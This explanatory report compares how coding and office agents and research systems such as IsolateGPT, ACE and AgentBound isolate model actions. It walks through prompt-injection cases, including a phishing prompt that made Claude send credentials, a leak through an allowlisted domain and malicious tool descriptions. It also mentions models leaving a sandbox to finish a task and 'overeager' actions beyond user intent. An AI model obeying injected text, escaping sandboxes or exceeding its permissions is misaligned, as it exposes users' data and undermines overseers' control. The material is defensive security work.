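A coding agent has to write to the project folder to be useful. The developer's editor and other tools read the same folder, and some of its files contain commands that these tools run. For example, the version-control program Git can run scripts called hooks when a developer saves a set of changes. If sandboxed code could write a hook, it wouldn't have to break out of the sandbox, because Git would later run the hook outside it with all the developer's permissions.

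Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to certain files even inside the writable folder, including Git hooks, editor settings, shell startup scripts, and the agent's own configuration. NVIDIA considers such blocks mandatory for the agent's configuration files and would not let the user approve an exception. A developer who wants to change one of these files has to edit it by hand.

A list of write-protected files can't cover every dangerous file, because a coding agent's job includes editing build scripts and tests. If the developer runs those tests outside the sandbox, the agent's code runs with the developer's full access. The developer should run them in a sandbox too, or read the changes first. The project folder is safe only if every program that uses it treats its contents as untrusted.

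### Files shared between two chats

In *A New Era in LLM Security*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) uploaded a file to OpenAI's GPT-4 in one chat, deleted the chat and opened a new one. The file was still there, even after they switched to another device. They note that a user who then asked GPT-4 to merge all the files into one document, and shared it, could reveal a file they thought they had deleted.

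This test is from 2024 and may not describe OpenAI's current service, but it shows that a sandbox can isolate code from the host without isolating one chat's files from another's. Anyone describing a sandbox should therefore specify what it isolates from what.

Everything in Wu and colleagues' test belonged to one user. If the support company used one sandbox for all its staff, a file from Ben's session could appear in Ana's, and the database's row policies couldn't prevent it. The company should create a new sandbox for each session and destroy it afterward. NVIDIA recommends either this or rebuilding the sandbox regularly, because a sandbox accumulates secrets and code from earlier work. Developers shouldn't assume that their cloud provider replaces sandboxes this way. Segarra and colleagues note that AWS Lambda and Azure Functions, two services that run code on request, can reuse a container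 for later calls.

### Testing the configuration

Many of these failures come from a wrong setting and not from a flaw in the isolation technology. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, developed a set of tests for finding such settings. It consists of 51 short Python programs, each of which checks whether code in the sandbox can do something that might be harmful:

| What the tests try | Number of tests |
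|---|---|
| Learn about the system, its folders and its files | 19 |
| Change files, their contents or their permissions | 17 |
| Communicate with the outside | 8 |
| Use up resources, gain administrator rights or shut the system down | 7 |

Some of these actions could damage the machine if they succeeded, so the researchers replaced them with harmless checks. For example, a test might check whether the code has permission to change a file, without changing it. A positive result indicates a risk but doesn't prove the action would work.

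Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on one installation of Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems. The installation ran untrusted code in containers under gVisor, blocked almost all network traffic, and limited the code's resources. The sandbox denied every attempt to communicate with the outside and every dangerous operation. The communication tests all succeeded when the researchers ran them directly on a laptop. Code in the sandbox could still read environment variables that included keys and internet addresses, which prompted the developers to review whether the container needed them.

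The exposed keys show why such tests are worth running even on a careful setup. A strong kernel boundary doesn't protect a secret that someone has placed inside it. The network block stopped code from sending the keys out directly, but the code could still have printed them.

The suite covers only Python on Linux, and the published results describe a single installation. It checks for known kinds of mistake, so passing it doesn't rule out an undiscovered flaw in gVisor or the kernel. Some of what it reports is harmless, such as access to the time zone, which most programs need.

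The support company could write a similar set of tests for `run_python`. They would try to read the settings file, list the environment variables, contact an outside address and the payment service, open a file from an earlier session, and use more than 512 MB of memory. Every attempt should fail except listing the variables, which should work but show no secrets. The company should repeat the tests after every configuration change and run them through the assistant. Anthropic warns that commands a user types directly into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so a test typed that way would usually not test the sandbox.

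## How shipped products isolate the model's actions

A company that buys an agent also gets the vendor's choices about what the agent can reach. To compare products, the buyer needs to know where the code runs, which files it can read and write, what network access it has, where credentials are stored, and who can grant exceptions.

Most of the evidence comes from vendors. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) is unusually detailed and covers three products and several failures. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) praises it and complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them.

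### claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork

claude.ai is a chat service that can also run code its model, Claude, has written. The code runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container, and its files last only for the session. It can't reach the user's computer, so most of Anthropic's security work before launch went into protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart. Network access depends on the plan. Anthropic turns it off at first for new Enterprise customers and gives Team customers access to package managers only, and an organisation's owner can change either setting. This design is the closest to what the support company needs for `run_python`. Its drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's own files.

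Claude Code runs on a developer's computer. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most Claude Code users were developers who could judge a command before approving it.

Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can read files, write only within the project folder, and contact no outside address unless someone allows it. But this protection has two large gaps:

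- The sandbox is off by default, and the developer has to turn it on according to Anthropic's documentation.
- It covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file tools, MCP connectors and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run directly on the computer.

A developer can close the second gap by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is still in beta. Anthropic tells developers to always do this when they turn off all permission prompts. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect the Git hooks of any repository the agent creates later. Anthropic advises developers to review whatever an unattended session created.

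Claude Code can also run in a virtual machine in Anthropic's cloud. The developer's GitHub token stays outside that machine. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, the code inside has a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks what the code is trying to do, such as whether it is pushing only to the agreed branch, before attaching the real token.

Cowork is for office work, and its users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on users judging whether a command was safe. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent could see only two folders on the computer, the one the user had chosen and a settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's own password store, and the virtual machine received a narrower token for each session, which could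 be revoked separately.

In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command has to run inside it. A persuasive injection or a tired user can lead that process to let a command run outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such process, so nothing could exempt a command from the sandbox. Anthropic designed that version assuming Claude would misbehave at some point, and Anthropic's models have sometimes left a sandbox to finish a task.

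Cowork's agent loop, the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls, originally ran inside the virtual machine. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the computer itself. Code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine, which controls the files and addresses that code can reach. Anthropic therefore considers the effect on security minimal.

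This is a good argument about code, but on the desktop the loop now also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local connectors, all outside the virtual machine. Cowork's own permission checks limit these actions, so a bug in those checks probably matters more than it did in the first version.

Users can give Cowork read-only access to a folder, read and write access, or write access without the right to delete. Administrators can restrict which folders users may choose. Anthropic has changed the product again since May and now says that Cowork runs sessions in the cloud, so that people can continue them on other devices. Its desktop documentation, however, still describes a local virtual machine for code.

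### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. It links this to approval fatigue, which NIST calls consent fatigue, and says the fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, a figure Anthropic first gave for its own internal use.

These are one company's figures about its own product, and neither measures safety directly. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who judged every request perfectly would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A 93% approval rate could therefore come from careful or careless users. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to measure how many harmful requests people approve.

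The 84% figure measures the drop in interruptions, which doesn't show that users are safer, since a product that never asked for permission would reduce interruptions by 100%. Safety depends on what commands can now do without approval. Because they can't write outside the project or use the network freely, letting them run without approval seems a good trade for fewer interruptions. The remaining prompts should also be more informative, because they appear when the agent tries to cross the boundary.

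Anthropic's other usage data is also ambiguous. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may have stopped paying attention to individual steps or found a better way to supervise. Supervising by interruption depends on the person noticing trouble, which gets harder as commands grow longer and several agents run at once.

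A model can also approve actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Few users would be annoyed by the false blocks, but the classifier misses too many overeager actions to be the only protection. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

### Settings that took effect before the user trusted the folder

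When a developer opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the developer had answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup. Those settings could define a hook, so a stranger who wrote the project could run a command on the developer's computer as soon as the developer opened the project.

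Anthropic fixed all three by not reading or running anything from the project until the user accepts the prompt. It advises other developers to treat the contents of a newly opened folder like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the computer.

The sandbox could not have helped, because it covers only the commands Claude runs and this command came from a hook. The fix also relies on another permission prompt, which someone who reviews ten projects a day may accept by reflex. The project's settings will then take effect as before. A developer who only wants to read a stranger's code should open it in a container or virtual machine that holds no credentials.

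### A leak through an approved domain

Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so its egress allowlist included the API's address. An outside researcher reported that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions that led Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. Every part of the sandbox worked as Anthropic had designed it, but the proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist.

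Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to do anything a program can do at that destination. It previously treated the entries as safe destinations. Its own service accepts uploads from any customer, so allowing the service's address also allowed uploads to anyone's account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those carrying the session's own token, which blocks requests that use an attacker's account. Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the check.

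The fix adds authorization to the proxy, which used to check only where a request was going and now also checks whose account it uses. A company can review its own allowlist by asking, for each address, whether a stranger could have an account there, as on GitHub.

Anthropic also concludes that standard components are more trustworthy than custom ones. gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up across its products, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. Three products at one company aren't much evidence, but the explanation is convincing, because attackers have been testing the standard components for years. A company that builds its own sandbox should spend most of its testing time on the code that joins the standard parts.

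### Security software that can't see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on staff computers to watch for suspicious programs and files. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could detect a running virtual machine but nothing that happened inside it, because the boundary that isolated Claude from the rest of the computer also blocked monitoring from outside.

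Anthropic's partial fix lets administrators export a log of events and read it afterwards, but the company acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If Claude deleted a folder of contracts, the log could help explain how, but nobody would have had a chance to stop it.

This is a drawback of strong isolation, and it's worst for companies that have to show regulators or customers that they monitor every computer. Before buying, they need to ask which events the product records, how quickly the records arrive, and whether code inside the sandbox could alter them.

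### When a tricked employee makes the request

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could reach Claude Code through its user. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague and included a prompt to run. Most of the prompt was routine, but it also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and in 25 repeat runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

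Anthropic's models do far better against ordinary prompt injection. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. These rates aren't directly comparable with the phishing result, which covers one prompt that had already worked once. But a clear reason for the large gap is that Anthropic's defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and in the phishing case the instructions came from the user.

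Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That may be a little generous to the model, since some contractors would question a request to send credentials to a stranger, but a company can't rely on contractors to do so either.

A role check would not have helped, because employees are allowed to read their own credentials. Anthropic names two boundaries that would have stopped the leak:

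- A file limit that kept the credentials folder out of the agent's reach.
- A network limit that blocked the upload, whoever had asked for it.

Claude Code's standard sandbox settings provide only the network limit, because commands in the sandbox can still read files outside the project. The proxy also has to block new addresses outright rather than prompt the user, because an employee who already believes the email will probably approve the request. Cowork's virtual machine would have provided the file limit automatically, unless the user had chosen a folder containing the credentials.

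After the test, the researchers posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The researchers then added a unique marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs either on a developer's computer or in OpenAI's cloud. For local use, OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which sets what commands can do, from the approval policy, which sets when Codex has to ask for approval. In the default mode, Codex can read files, edit the project and run routine commands in it, but it has to ask before editing anything else or using the network. Unlike Claude Code's sandbox, Codex's is on by default. Codex also has a read-only mode and an unrestricted mode, which OpenAI labels "danger-full-access".

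Codex also protects more of the project folder than Claude Code does. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands in the default mode can't change anything in the `.git` folder or in two folders of agent settings. Git saves commits in `.git`, so Codex has to leave the sandbox to commit. This is less convenient than protecting only the hooks, but OpenAI doesn't have to predict which of Git's files could be dangerous. Depending on the setup, Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

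One Codex setting turns on network access for commands, and another limits that access to certain addresses. With only the first setting on, commands can contact any address, so a developer who wants Codex to install one package could easily give it access to the whole internet by accident.

OpenAI can send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. The reviewer looks for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. It must reject actions that carry the most serious risks, and it may allow other high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorization. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Using a reviewer keeps users from approving requests by reflex, but the phishing test suggests that a reviewer that gives weight to the user's authorization might accept a harmful request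 from a user who has been tricked. The ban on the most serious risks would then have to block it.

In the cloud, Codex runs in a container and splits each job into two phases. Setup scripts run first, with network access and any secrets they need to install software. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the developer has allowed internet access. A prompt injection therefore can't make the agent leak these secrets unless a setup script has copied them into a file. But the agent also can't test anything that requires a login.

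OpenAI (2026) has also described how it sets up Codex for its own staff. Administrators set rules that users can't override, including a ban on the unrestricted mode. Codex can contact expected sites, can't contact certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Login credentials stay in the operating system's password store. Some read-only commands, such as those that display a proposed code change, can run outside the sandbox without approval.

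OpenAI's sample configuration allows access to every address under OpenAI's own domain. Cowork's failure is a reason to ask what a program could do at those addresses and whose account it could use.

Ordinary security software can report that Codex started a program or contacted an address, but not why. Codex can help fill this gap by logging the user's prompts, approvals, tool results and blocked connections. OpenAI's security team uses these logs to work out whether a suspicious event came from a normal request, a mistake or an attack. Log export is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on before an incident to have these records afterward.

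For narrower access, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine file and network rules, which a developer can choose to suit the task.

### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly the Copilot coding agent, takes a task such as fixing a bug and returns a proposed change for someone to review. It usually runs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs. GitHub recommends running the agent on GitHub's own machines, because each session then gets a fresh virtual machine. Sessions can also run in a lighter cloud sandbox, which GitHub can stop and later restore with its files. The agent can reach only the repository it is working in, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*.

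The strongest limits are on what happens to the agent's work:

- The agent can push changes to only one branch.
- A person has to review and merge the changes. The agent can't approve its own work, and neither can the user who asked for it.
- Automated jobs don't run on the new code until someone with write access approves them, unless an administrator has turned this rule off.

The second rule is the separation of duty that the support company wanted for large refunds. GitHub enforces it in the service rather than relying on the agent to follow it. The third rule guards against trusted programs running files that the agent wrote. Automated jobs often have powerful credentials, so the agent's code could do more damage in those jobs than in its own sandbox.

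GitHub also limits whose text reaches the agent. Only people with write access to the repository can give it work, and it never sees comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes text that doesn't appear on the page before passing a message to the agent. This would have removed the invisible instructions from ticket 4812, but an attacker could write the same instructions in plain view and hope that nobody reads the ticket closely. The support company can't copy the rule about comments, because its agent has to read tickets from strangers.

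A firewall limits the agent's internet access. By default it allows the GitHub hosts that Copilot needs and many package registries and similar sites. GitHub says the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from the command line, not MCP connectors or setup steps, and that a sophisticated attack may get around it. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning with the address and the command to the proposed change, which can alert the reviewer to an attack.

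Companies can write firewall rules that allow part of a site instead of a whole domain. Each rule then permits less, but it doesn't control which account a request uses.

Repository administrators can turn the firewall off or add to its list unless the organisation prevents it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organisation owners could set these rules for all repositories at once. By default, each repository's administrators still decide. Owners should set the rules centrally, because otherwise a company with 200 repositories has to trust 200 sets of administrators.

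Copilot protects secrets less well than the other cloud products covered here. A company can give the agent secrets to use in its sessions. The agent can't see the other secrets that the company stores for GitHub Actions, but its code can read any secret it has been given, and only the firewall and the reviewer can keep that secret from reaching an outsider. The company should therefore give the agent credentials with very limited permissions.

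### Google's managed agents

Google's Antigravity agent, which developers can use through the Gemini API, runs in Linux sandboxes that Google hosts. It can run commands, install packages and work on files the developer supplies. According to Google's *Environments in managed agents*, the sandboxes have unrestricted outbound network access by default, but developers can limit it to an allowlist or turn the network off.

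Google treats credentials much more strictly. The developer stores a secret with Google and names the domains that should receive it. As with Claude Code's placeholders, a proxy outside the sandbox supplies the secret, so the agent's code never has it. An environment variable gets this protection only if the developer marks its value as a stored credential. If they enter a password in the settings as ordinary text, the sandbox receives the password.

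Several of Google's own examples attach a GitHub token in this safe way and then allow connections to every other domain. The token can't leak, but as in the example of Ana's chart, the data is still exposed, because the agent can send the private code it downloads with the token to any domain.

Google's business version of the service has the opposite default and gives the agent no outside network access until the developer sets an allowlist (*Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*). When the developer connects stored files, the sandbox gets a token for those files only. Both versions use the Antigravity software, so a team that tests an agent with one and releases it with the other should check the network settings again. Moving to the business version may break an agent that needs the network, and moving away from it may give an agent network access without anybody noticing.

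Both versions also keep a sandbox's files for seven days after its last use, and anyone with the project key and the sandbox's identifier can resume it. This is convenient for long projects, but an application with many users needs a separate sandbox for each session and should delete it when the session ends instead of waiting for it to expire.

### The designs compared

The table shows each product's default settings. Administrators can tighten most of them, and users can loosen many of them unless an administrator prevents it.

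| Product | Where code runs | Files | Network at the start | Credentials | Who can grant exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files for one session | Off for new Enterprise customers, package managers only for Team | The container can't reach those on the user's computer | The organisation's owner, for network access |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | The user's computer | Commands can read widely but write only in the project | Off | On the computer, where commands may be able to read them | The user, within any limits that administrators set |
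| Cowork on the desktop | Code in a virtual machine, agent loop on the computer | Folders the user has connected | Follows the organisation's settings | In the computer's password store, with a limited token for the session | The user connects folders, and administrators can restrict them |
| Codex on a computer | Operating-system sandbox | Can read files but write only in the project, apart from protected folders | Off | Administrators can require the system's password store | The user or a reviewing model, within administrators' rules |
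| Codex in the cloud | Container on OpenAI's servers | The project | On during setup, then off | Available only during setup | The developer who configures the environment |
| Copilot cloud agent | Virtual machine on GitHub Actions, or a cloud sandbox | One repository, with changes going to one branch | GitHub and a list of package sites | The agent can read the secrets assigned to it | Repository administrators, unless the organisation's owner prevents it |
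| Google's managed agents, Gemini API | Linux sandbox on Google's servers | Files the developer supplies, kept for seven days after last use | Unrestricted | A proxy adds stored secrets outside the sandbox | The developer who configures the environment |

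## Isolating apps and connectors from one another

Suppose the support company adds a parcel tracker to the assistant so that Ana can tell customers where their orders are. An outside firm wrote the tracker, and nobody at the company has read its code. The whole assistant runs in a well-configured sandbox, which protects the company's other systems. But the tracker is in the same sandbox as the tickets, the order records and the email tool.

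The tracker can affect all of these without bypassing any barrier. Its description and results go into the model's context (the text the model reads before each reply), along with the conversation and every other app's text. If the tracker's description asks for the customer's full record, the model may send the tracker that record along with the tracking number. If a tracking result contains instructions about email, the model may follow them.

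*Les Dissonances* (2025) describes two ways for a malicious tool to corrupt another tool's work. If it runs first, it can change what the other tool receives. If it runs afterwards, it can change the other tool's result before the user sees it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined permissions of all its tools:

attacker's reach = perms(tool₁) ∪ perms(tool₂) ∪ … ∪ perms(toolₙ)

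Apps can also interfere with each other by accident. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests in which none of the apps was malicious. In the first, a user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and then booked a flight through a travel app. The travel app's description included a request for any personal information already on record, so the model passed on the surgery details. In the second, the model had instructions from a fiction-writing app to be imaginative and from a symptom checker to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and pain, the model mixed a story into the diagnosis.

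### One model for each app

Web browsers had a similar problem once websites became programs, and Chrome now runs different sites in separate processes. IsolateGPT does the same for apps. Each app runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model and memory. A central "hub" receives the user's requests, chooses the apps and keeps a record of all conversations. Spokes can exchange messages only through the hub.

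The hub and each spoke have an operator that sends and receives these messages. An operator is ordinary code without a language model, so text in a message can't make it deviate from its fixed steps.

Suppose a user asks IsolateGPT to email John Doe the annual report from a cloud drive:

1. The hub's operator passes the request to the hub's planner, a language model. The planner picks the email app as the main app and the cloud drive app as a helper.
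2. The operator starts the email app's spoke. With the user's permission, it hands over the request and any data the app needs.
3. The email spoke's model finds that it needs a file from elsewhere. Its operator asks the hub for that function, and the hub replies with the format for a request and a response.
4. The email spoke's operator sends a request in that format. The hub asks the user for permission and then forwards the request to the cloud drive's spoke.
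5. The cloud drive's spoke checks the format, fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with the user's permission.
6. The user confirms the email before it goes out, because nobody can undo sending it.

IsolateGPT's message formats specify the function and the type of data in each message, and its operators drop any message that doesn't fit. Code can check a date, a whole number or a web address. Free text is harder to check because it can contain instructions, so IsolateGPT relies on the user to screen it. Users can save a permission so they aren't asked again, but they still have to confirm irreversible actions.

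Some tasks, such as comparing fares from two ride services, need several apps that have no reason to share data. IsolateGPT runs each app in its own spoke and combines the results in a spoke that has no app.

### What IsolateGPT stops and what it costs

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that had the same features but no isolation. They tested both with 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another, steal its data or steal data from the system's memory. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, an attack could succeed only if the user granted a permission, and a permission request appeared in 7.6% of cases. IsolateGPT's hub added a warning to all of these requests, because it compares each request with its own plan for the task.

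Isolation would have helped even a careless user, since one who approved everything would have let through at most 7.6% of the attacks. Both systems used GPT-4, and current models resist injection much better, so the gap between the systems would probably be smaller today.

The warnings are useful only if they rarely appear on legitimate requests. The hub makes its plan before the task starts, but an app may need help partway through that isn't in the plan. Frequent warnings in such cases would lead to consent fatigue.

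Isolation barely affected how well the system worked. Both versions gave the right final answer on every task that used one app or several separate apps, and on 95% of tasks in which apps had to work together. It did make some tasks much slower:

| What the query needed | Number of queries | Time without isolation | Time with IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
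| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Isolation added less than 30% to the time taken by 78 of the 103 queries (75.73%). That share is high partly because 62 of the queries needed at most one app, and isolation matters most when a query needs several. Most of the extra time went on planning and on finding the right data in memory. In a sample of the queries, the isolated version also cost 1.85 times as much. Wu and colleagues started every spoke from scratch, so keeping spokes running would make the system faster.

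### Attacks inside one app, and the user's consent

IsolateGPT tries to stop an attack on one app from spreading to others, but it doesn't protect an app from what it reads. If a malicious email takes over the email app's model, the attacker can misuse whatever that app can already do. In a test with real Gmail and Google Drive connections, a malicious email made an unprotected system send out a private document and delete the emails that would have revealed the theft. In IsolateGPT, the email app couldn't get the document without the user's consent.

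Isolating apps from one another doesn't block the hidden instructions in ticket 4812 if one app both reads tickets and issues refunds, because the instructions never have to cross a boundary between apps. The company would have to put reading tickets and issuing refunds in separate apps, and a person would still have to review what passes between them.

Consent can also be too coarse. When the user in the travel test refused to share the medical app's data, the travel app also lost access to the user's name and email address, so the user had to type them again. A user in a hurry might share everything next time.

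### The case against trusting descriptions and results

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, attacked IsolateGPT's public code and found that text from an app could still influence the hub. The hub's planner reads the apps' descriptions, and a second model in the hub reads each app's raw result before choosing the next step. The researchers used two ride apps, one of them malicious, and demonstrated three attacks:

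- Text in the malicious app's description made the planner leave out the rival app. The user saw only one fare and had no sign that anything was missing.
- Text in the malicious app's result made the hub report the rival's fare as $85 instead of $54.
- Text in the result made the hub stop before it ran the other app, and the user got only a vague error message.

IsolateGPT had tested a similar attempt to raise a rival's fare, which failed because the instruction stayed inside the malicious app's spoke. It also assumed that someone reviews an app's description before users can install it. A careful app store review might catch the first attack, but it can't catch the other two, because the results don't exist until the app runs.

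An app can influence a task that doesn't need it. Slides by Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, give the example of a user who wants to email a file. A calculator app's description contains an instruction to delete files, and the model reads it because the app is installed.

### Planning before reading about the apps

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases. In the first phase, a language model sees the user's request but nothing about the installed apps. It invents "abstract apps" for the functions it expects to need and writes a short program that uses them. For the annual report, the program might be:

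```
report = FileReader("annual_report.pdf")
EmailSender("John Doe", report)
```

CaMeL also plans before reading untrusted data, but its planner must be told which tools are available. ACE plans without that information, so a malicious tool description can't add or remove steps.

In the second phase, ACE matches each abstract app with an installed app. It first discards installed apps whose descriptions are clearly unrelated. Another model then compares the remaining candidates with the abstract app one at a time and writes code to convert between their inputs and outputs. Because ACE makes each comparison separately, the text in one app's description can't bias the model against another app. A malicious developer can still exaggerate what their own app does.

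If several installed apps would work, ACE can choose between them by privilege. In *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, a plan ranks above another if its privileges are a strict subset of the other's. For example, a plan that needs the network and files ranks above one that also needs system control. If one plan needs only the network and the other needs only files, ACE doesn't rank them, because neither set of privileges contains the other.

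ACE also checks where data would go before anything runs. Each piece of data has a label, which can be a set of categories such as "financial" or "personal", and each app has a clearance. An app may receive data x₁ to xₙ only if

label(x₁) ∪ … ∪ label(xₙ) ⊆ clearance(app)

Suppose a plan loads bank details and then emails them. The details have the label {financial}, and the email app's clearance is {personal}, so ACE rejects the plan. The check also follows loops and branches, because a loop might send an empty message on its first pass, then load the bank details and send them on its second.

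The third phase runs the program. Each app gets its own container with only the privileges it needs, and an orchestrator made of ordinary code passes data between them. ACE treats an app's result as a value of the expected type and never uses a model to choose the next step from it. In the fare example, the malicious app returned a sentence where the program expected a number. ACE reported an error for that app and showed the other fare correctly. If the program had expected text, the misleading sentence could have reached the user, but it couldn't have changed which apps ran.

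### What ACE achieves and where it fails

With ACE, no attacker's app ran in any of the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. On ASB, attackers' apps ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. In those three, ACE had picked the attacker's app because its description fitted the task, such as analysing a market, and not because of the injected text.

Li and colleagues reasonably don't count those three as security failures, but all three show what ACE doesn't prevent. A malicious app that does a useful job will sometimes be the best match and receive whatever data the plan gives it, though the container and the clearance limit the damage.

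ACE's ability to complete tasks depended heavily on the model. On InjecAgent, it ran the expected app without an error in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o, and in 85.3% when o3-mini did the matching. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B, the rates were about 60%. These models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer matching mistakes. On a more realistic test that also scored the final answers, ACE with GPT-4.1 answered 95% of questions correctly with one tool, 80% with 26 tools and 85.7% when the questions were about a small database.

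Some of ACE's failures occur because its planner can't see which apps are installed. When one user asked it to "find my future flight", the planner invented an app that searches for flights to book, but the installed app searched for existing reservations. ACE found no match and stopped. Seeing the installed apps would probably have prevented the error, but ACE's security depends on hiding them from the planner. Users can avoid such failures by adding detail to their requests.

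ACE also relies on correct labels. If nobody marks the bank details as financial, the check can't detect the leak. The 2025 version handled single requests without follow-up questions. Like CaMeL, ACE doesn't suit tasks whose steps only become clear along the way.

A query took between 11 and 21 seconds with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and cost between $0.01 and $0.55. The matching phase accounts for much of the cost because it may need a model call for every pair of abstract and installed apps. Three abstract apps and 26 installed ones form 78 pairs, but the first filter removes many of them.

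Li and colleagues also compare ACE's speed with IsolateGPT's published times. ACE took 11.7 seconds on the single-tool task, against 39.2 for IsolateGPT. But IsolateGPT was running on the older and slower GPT-4, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to ACE's design.

### Declared permissions for connectors

IsolateGPT and ACE are research systems. Most companies link models to other software through MCP connectors, and these often run as ordinary programs with all the permissions of the user who started them. Cowork, for instance, runs local connectors outside its virtual machine.

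*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme modelled on Android, where an app has to declare its permissions. Each connector comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. When the connector starts, the user chooses the specific folder or address it can access. AgentBound then runs the connector in its own container and blocks all other access. If something asks for a kind of access that isn't in the manifest, AgentBound stops the connector.

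Few developers will write manifests for software that already works, so the researchers had language models generate them from the source code of 296 popular connectors. According to these manifests:

- 83.1% need to contact the network.
- 79.6% need to read environment variables, which may include passwords.
- 74.1% need to read files.
- 49.3% need to write files.

A connector that needs both network access and a password can leak the password, so granting access by category isn't enough. The manifest or the user has to specify the exact variable the connector can read and the exact address it can contact.

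Bühler and colleagues report that the generated manifests were 80.9% accurate. They sent 96 manifests to the connectors' developers and got no reply about 74% of them. Developers accepted 17 and rejected 4, which gives the 80.9% figure. The sample is small, and the developers who replied may not be typical.

The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 connectors. The generated versions agreed with 96.5% of the individual entries, but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Most of the mistakes were missing permissions, which would stop a connector from working properly rather than give it extra access. A developer should still read a generated manifest before relying on it.

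AgentBound blocked attacks that needed forbidden files or addresses, such as one in which a modified Google Maps connector tried to contact an unknown server. AgentBound couldn't stop an attack that hid an instruction to redirect a cryptocurrency payment in the description of a connector for telling the time. A different connector made the payment, using access it was supposed to have. The container separated the two programs, but the model's context still contained text from both. Stopping both kinds of attack requires separating the text as well, as IsolateGPT and ACE do.

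The containers added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a connector's startup time and less than a millisecond to each operation, so speed is a poor reason to run connectors without them.

### How much access connectors ask for

Much of the excess access comes from setup instructions. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, examined 254 public connectors for SQL databases in a study published in November. They sorted database operations into reading, writing and administration, then compared what each connector's instructions requested with what its code did:

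| Finding | Connectors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a higher class of access than its code uses | 207 | 81.5% |
| Requests root, superuser or all privileges | 47 | 18.5% |
| Contains a real password or login in its code | 46 | 18.1% |

Of the 47 connectors that requested complete control, 31 contained only code for reading and adding records. One requested a superuser account to read three tables.

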